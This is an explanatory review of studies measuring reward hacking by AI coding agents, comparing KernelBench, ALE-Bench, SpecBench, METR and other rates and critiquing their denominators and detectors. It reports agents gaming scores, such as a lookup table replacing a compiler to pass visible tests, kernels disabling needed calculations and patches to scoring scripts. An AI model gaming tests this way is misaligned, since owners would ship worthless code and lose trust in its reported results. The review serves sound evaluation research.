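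Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each worked in five configurations, one ordinary and four in which the agent sometimes reviewed its own work. Each run lasted 100 steps, and every combination had three runs. This gives 1,935 planned runs for KernelBench (43 × 3 × 5 × 3) and 450 for ALE-Bench.

Reward hacking occurred in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones. A run counted as reward hacking if its public score improved and its hidden score did not. For a kernel, this meant a public speedup above 1x with either a hidden speedup of 1x or less or a failure in the training program.

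A model with a lower rate can still have larger losses. In the ordinary configuration, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on KernelBench (70.5%, compared with 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5) but the largest average difference between public and hidden gains.

### Why honest work can count as a hack

The definition depends only on the two scores, not on how the agent got them. So it includes deliberate tricks, such as switching off the calculations a model needs to learn, as well as kernels that are correct and faster but too minor to affect training.

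Suppose a kernel runs 1.5 times as fast as the original, and its operation takes up 2% of the training time. The speedup of the whole program is

1 ÷ (0.98 + 0.02 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 1.007

If timing errors are typically about 1%, the measured speedup will be 1x or less about a quarter of the time. In those cases, the study would label a useful kernel a hack.

The ALE-Bench figure includes ordinary overfitting, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an agent might try 100 settings for a packing program on five public cases and keep the best. Some of that setting's advantage will be luck, and it may do no better than the original on the full set of cases. The agent has not cheated, and a human programmer could easily do the same.

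The 73.8% figure is useful to someone who wants faster training, because it shows how often a kernel's measured gain failed to carry over. It does not show how often agents cheated, and the study did not check whether security or maintainability got worse.

### Asking the agent to review its own work

In four of the configurations, the model sometimes reviewed its edits and scores to judge whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it concluded that it was, a warning was added to later prompts, but the score did not change.

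| When the agent reviewed its work | Hacking rate, KernelBench | Hacking rate, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Random reviews at 15% reduced the KernelBench rate by 17 points, and reviewing each new best score gave the best result, a reduction of 19 points. If random reviews help, it is odd that they worked at 15% but not at 10% or 20%. Reviewing each new best score also gave the worst result on ALE-Bench, where the rate rose by almost 21 points, though a few of the ten tasks could account for much of that rise. The results do not support self-review as a general remedy while the agent is still rewarded for the public score.

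### Do longer searches make it worse?

On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a hidden gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that most of the real improvements come in the early steps and that later steps increasingly build on exploits.

The difference could also grow because more tasks show any public gain at all after a longer search. An invented example with 100 tasks gives almost the same figures:

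| Steps | Tasks with a public gain | Tasks with a hidden gain | Difference | Hidden gains as a share of public gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 14 | 26 | 35% |
| 100 | 90 | 32 | 58 | 36% |

Here the difference more than doubles, but a public gain is just as likely to be real after 100 steps as after 10. The two published percentages fit either explanation, and under both, an owner who accepts every public gain ends up with more worthless rewrites after a longer search.

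### SpecBench and its gap between test suites

Zhao and colleagues reprint the workshop paper in an appendix to *SpecBench* and call it a previous version of the work. The two papers are therefore stages of one project and are not independent evidence, although their main experiments differ.

In *SpecBench*, agents build 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents try to pass visible tests, and the benchmark measures overfitting as the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates. Because the agents aren't trying to make the programs faster, the results provide little evidence about how much optimising for speed degrades other properties.

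Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's average gap was about 43 to 48 points, depending on how it searched for solutions. The gaps among the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, a program's parts passed their separate tests but did not work together.

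The lookup table that the agent wrote in place of a compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded the compiler because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests.

A small gap between visible and hidden test scores is not always a good sign. In the compiler task, some programs had a gap of zero because they did not work at all. A large gap can also have an innocent cause. The researchers tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a different test suite from the one used in its development. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. It handled almost all valid programs correctly, but it also accepted invalid ones, such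 as a program that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The development suite contained only valid programs, so it would not have revealed the missing error checks.

Adding visible tests that combined several features reduced the gap for a database from 35 points to 9, but increased the gap for the C compiler by 25 points.

### Earlier and later measurements

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported unusually high rates of reward hacking on RE-Bench, its set of research-engineering tasks, especially by OpenAI's o3. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a later replication of part of this work by a software engineer on a short AI safety course. On one optimisation task, a language-model judge flagged reward hacking in all ten of o3's runs, and in three of ten after a change to the instructions. The experiment is very small,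 but chance alone would seldom produce such a large difference. The hacking rate evidently depends on the wording of the task as well as on the model.

The rate also depends on the software around the model. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), also at Weco AI, had a system rewrite a research agent's code over eight days and keep the versions that scored best. They then tested three versions, all using Gemini 3 Flash, on 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program. The original version hacked in 21 of the 38 (55%), an intermediate version in 15 (39%) and the final version in 12 (32%). An agent designed by the company's engineers hacked in 39%.

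Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system never explicitly optimised for less reward hacking. But it chose versions by their scores on held-out data, which favours agents whose gains carry over to new conditions. The final version's prompts also included a reminder that a hidden test would decide the model's score. Both make the fall in reward hacking less surprising, and 38 combinations are too few to measure it precisely.

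The measured rate can vary tenfold depending on who or what checks the code. Of the 453 fast kernels in the review by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 flagged 40 (8.8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14 (3.1%). Both models flagged six (1.3%), and the researchers confirmed four (0.9%). The lowest figure may leave out real faults, because the eight kernels that only Claude flagged used incorrect algebra whose results happened to fall within the test's tolerance.

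### The published rates side by side

The table lists the main rates from this and earlier sections. "Hidden score" means the researchers compared the public result with one the agent could not see.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result | Detector | Optimiser | Main type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Submissions that the evaluator rejected | 589 of about 4,060 (14.5%) | Automatic checks and a language model | Nvidia's coding agents | False measurement; hidden cost (precision) |
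| Shetty and Jain | Hacks among patches that passed the tests | 18% on average, up to 30% | GPT-5 | Leading models of 2025 | All three |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, KernelBench | Public gain without a hidden gain | 73.8% (1,935 runs planned) | Hidden score | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 | Overfitting; some honest kernels |
| The same study, ALE-Bench | Public gain without a hidden gain | 46.8% (450 runs planned) | Hidden score | The same three models | Overfitting |
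| Srikanth and colleagues | Public gain that did not carry over to training | 12 to 21 of 38 (32% to 55%) | Hidden score | Gemini 3 Flash | Overfitting; some honest kernels |
| Zhang and colleagues | Exploits among kernels still faster than PyTorch | 4 of 453 (0.9%) | Two language models, then people | Models tested in May 2026 | Overfitting |
| *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* | Hacked runs on one task | 10 of 10, then 3 of 10 | Language model | o3 | Not broken down |
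| *InferenceBench* | Server runs that broke the rules | 11 of 180 (6.1%) | AI agent | 15 agents | False measurement in the cases described |
| Cui and colleagues | Agent and task combinations with a shortcut | 7 of 84 (8.3%) | Researchers reading the records | Seven agents | Overfitting |
| Deng and colleagues | Fast patches judged to be hacks | 18 on 100 tasks | Language model and special checks | One agent | False measurement |
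| Dristi and Dwyer | Changed behaviour among rewrites that passed the tests | 202 (about 7%) | Differential testing | Six older models | Overfitting |
| Chen and colleagues | Chains of performance requests that ended less secure | 38.2% | Semgrep | GPT-4o | Hidden cost, if the code became faster |
| Sun, Ståhl and colleagues | Working rewrites for speed with more security findings | 1 of 25 (4%) | CodeQL | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner | Hidden cost |
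| Schneider and colleagues | Binaries with a branch that depends on a secret | 429 of 5,716 (7.5%) | Emulator | GCC, LLVM | Hidden cost, if the code became faster |
| Brown and colleagues | Debloating attempts without a sound, robust result | 87% | Tests on varied inputs | Ten debloating tools | Overfitting; hidden cost; outright failure |

The rows cannot be ranked by danger because they count different kinds of failure. The 87% for debloating includes tools that produced no working program, which an owner would notice at once, while the 7.5% for compilers includes only leaks that no ordinary test would reveal.

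### One hundred attempts, three rates

Comparing or averaging the best-known figures, 14.5%, 30% and 73.8%, would be a mistake because such rates can differ widely even when the behaviour is identical, as an invented example shows.

An optimiser makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks. Fourteen of the 100 attempts are hacks, two in each of seven tasks. Fifty attempts pass the tests, including all 14 hacks. For each task, the optimiser returns the attempt with the highest score, which is a hack in all seven affected tasks.

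| What is counted | Hacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 14 of 100 | 14% |
| Attempts that passed the tests | 14 of 50 | 28% |
| Programs returned to the owner | 7 of 10 | 70% |

The published figures use different denominators. Nvidia's 14.5% is a share of submissions, GSO's 30% is a share of attempts, and Weco AI's 73.8% is a share of optimisation runs, each of which could involve 100 steps.

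The studies also use different criteria. Nvidia rejected kernels that used 16-bit arithmetic for a 32-bit task. GSO's judge looked for patches that gamed the benchmark, which could include patches that deleted a feature such as pickling. The Weco AI study included any kernel that failed to speed up training. The average of the three figures, 39.4%, therefore does not describe any real group of programs. The 14.5-point gap for Claude's C compiler is a difference between two pass rates and is unrelated to the 14.5% of submissions that Nvidia rejected.

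### Why the rates may be too high or too low

Benchmarks probably make cheating look more common than it is in ordinary work. They score the agent on a single number, often allow many attempts, and sometimes let the agent see the tests. *EvilGenie* is designed to make cheating easy. The US standards agency NIST warns evaluators to look for loopholes in their tasks, partly because models may have learned reward hacking during training. A company's own project may have fewer loopholes, and its developers would normally read at least some of the changes.

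Detectors can also flag reasonable changes. In the self-rewriting experiment at Weco AI, the scoring script for one task aborted every test case if a single one failed. The final agent added a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues describe the patch as a repair, and it does seem to have made the scoring fairer, but a detector that flags any change to the scoring would still report it as a false measurement.

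Other features of these studies make the rates too low. Lin and colleagues removed problems that agents could exploit because of ambiguous task descriptions before counting. Cui and colleagues looked mainly at suspiciously large speedups. Researchers can also count only the losses they think to look for. A benchmark has no supplier who relies on a field that looks unused and no customer with an old browser, so none of the rates would include changes that break the software for them.

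Reports from real software have the same weakness, since a key left in memory produces no symptom. The collections of compiler bugs also don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many compilations the 122 or 280 cases came from.

These biases do not cancel out, because they affect different rates. Artificial benchmark conditions mostly inflate the reported rates of false measurement and overfitting, while hidden costs are mostly underreported because they are hard to notice. The evidence is therefore weakest for security and maintainability, where a low published rate may only mean that few people have looked.

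### Two rates that nobody seems to have published

No published study appears to report what share of merged optimisation changes weaken security. The experiments with repeated prompts used small programs and had no human review. Peng and colleagues studied real pull requests but did not measure security.

A study would have to be large to show whether performance changes weaken security more often than ordinary changes do. If 2% of performance changes and 1% of ordinary changes weakened security, researchers would need to examine about 2,300 merged changes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if they recognised every fault. Peng and colleagues' sample contains only about 615 merged changes by agents (54.4% of 1,130). A smaller study could still set an upper limit on the rate. If reviewers examined 300 changes and found none that weakened security, the true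 rate would probably be below about 1%.

There also appears to be no published figure for how often optimisation changes make code harder to maintain. The studies that follow agents' code after merging cover all kinds of work, not only optimisation. To isolate the effect of optimisation, researchers would have to compare optimised functions with similar unoptimised ones, recording how long later changes took and how many faults those changes introduced. They would also have to account for how heavily each function is used, since programmers tend to optimise the busiest parts of a program, which may need more changes anyway.
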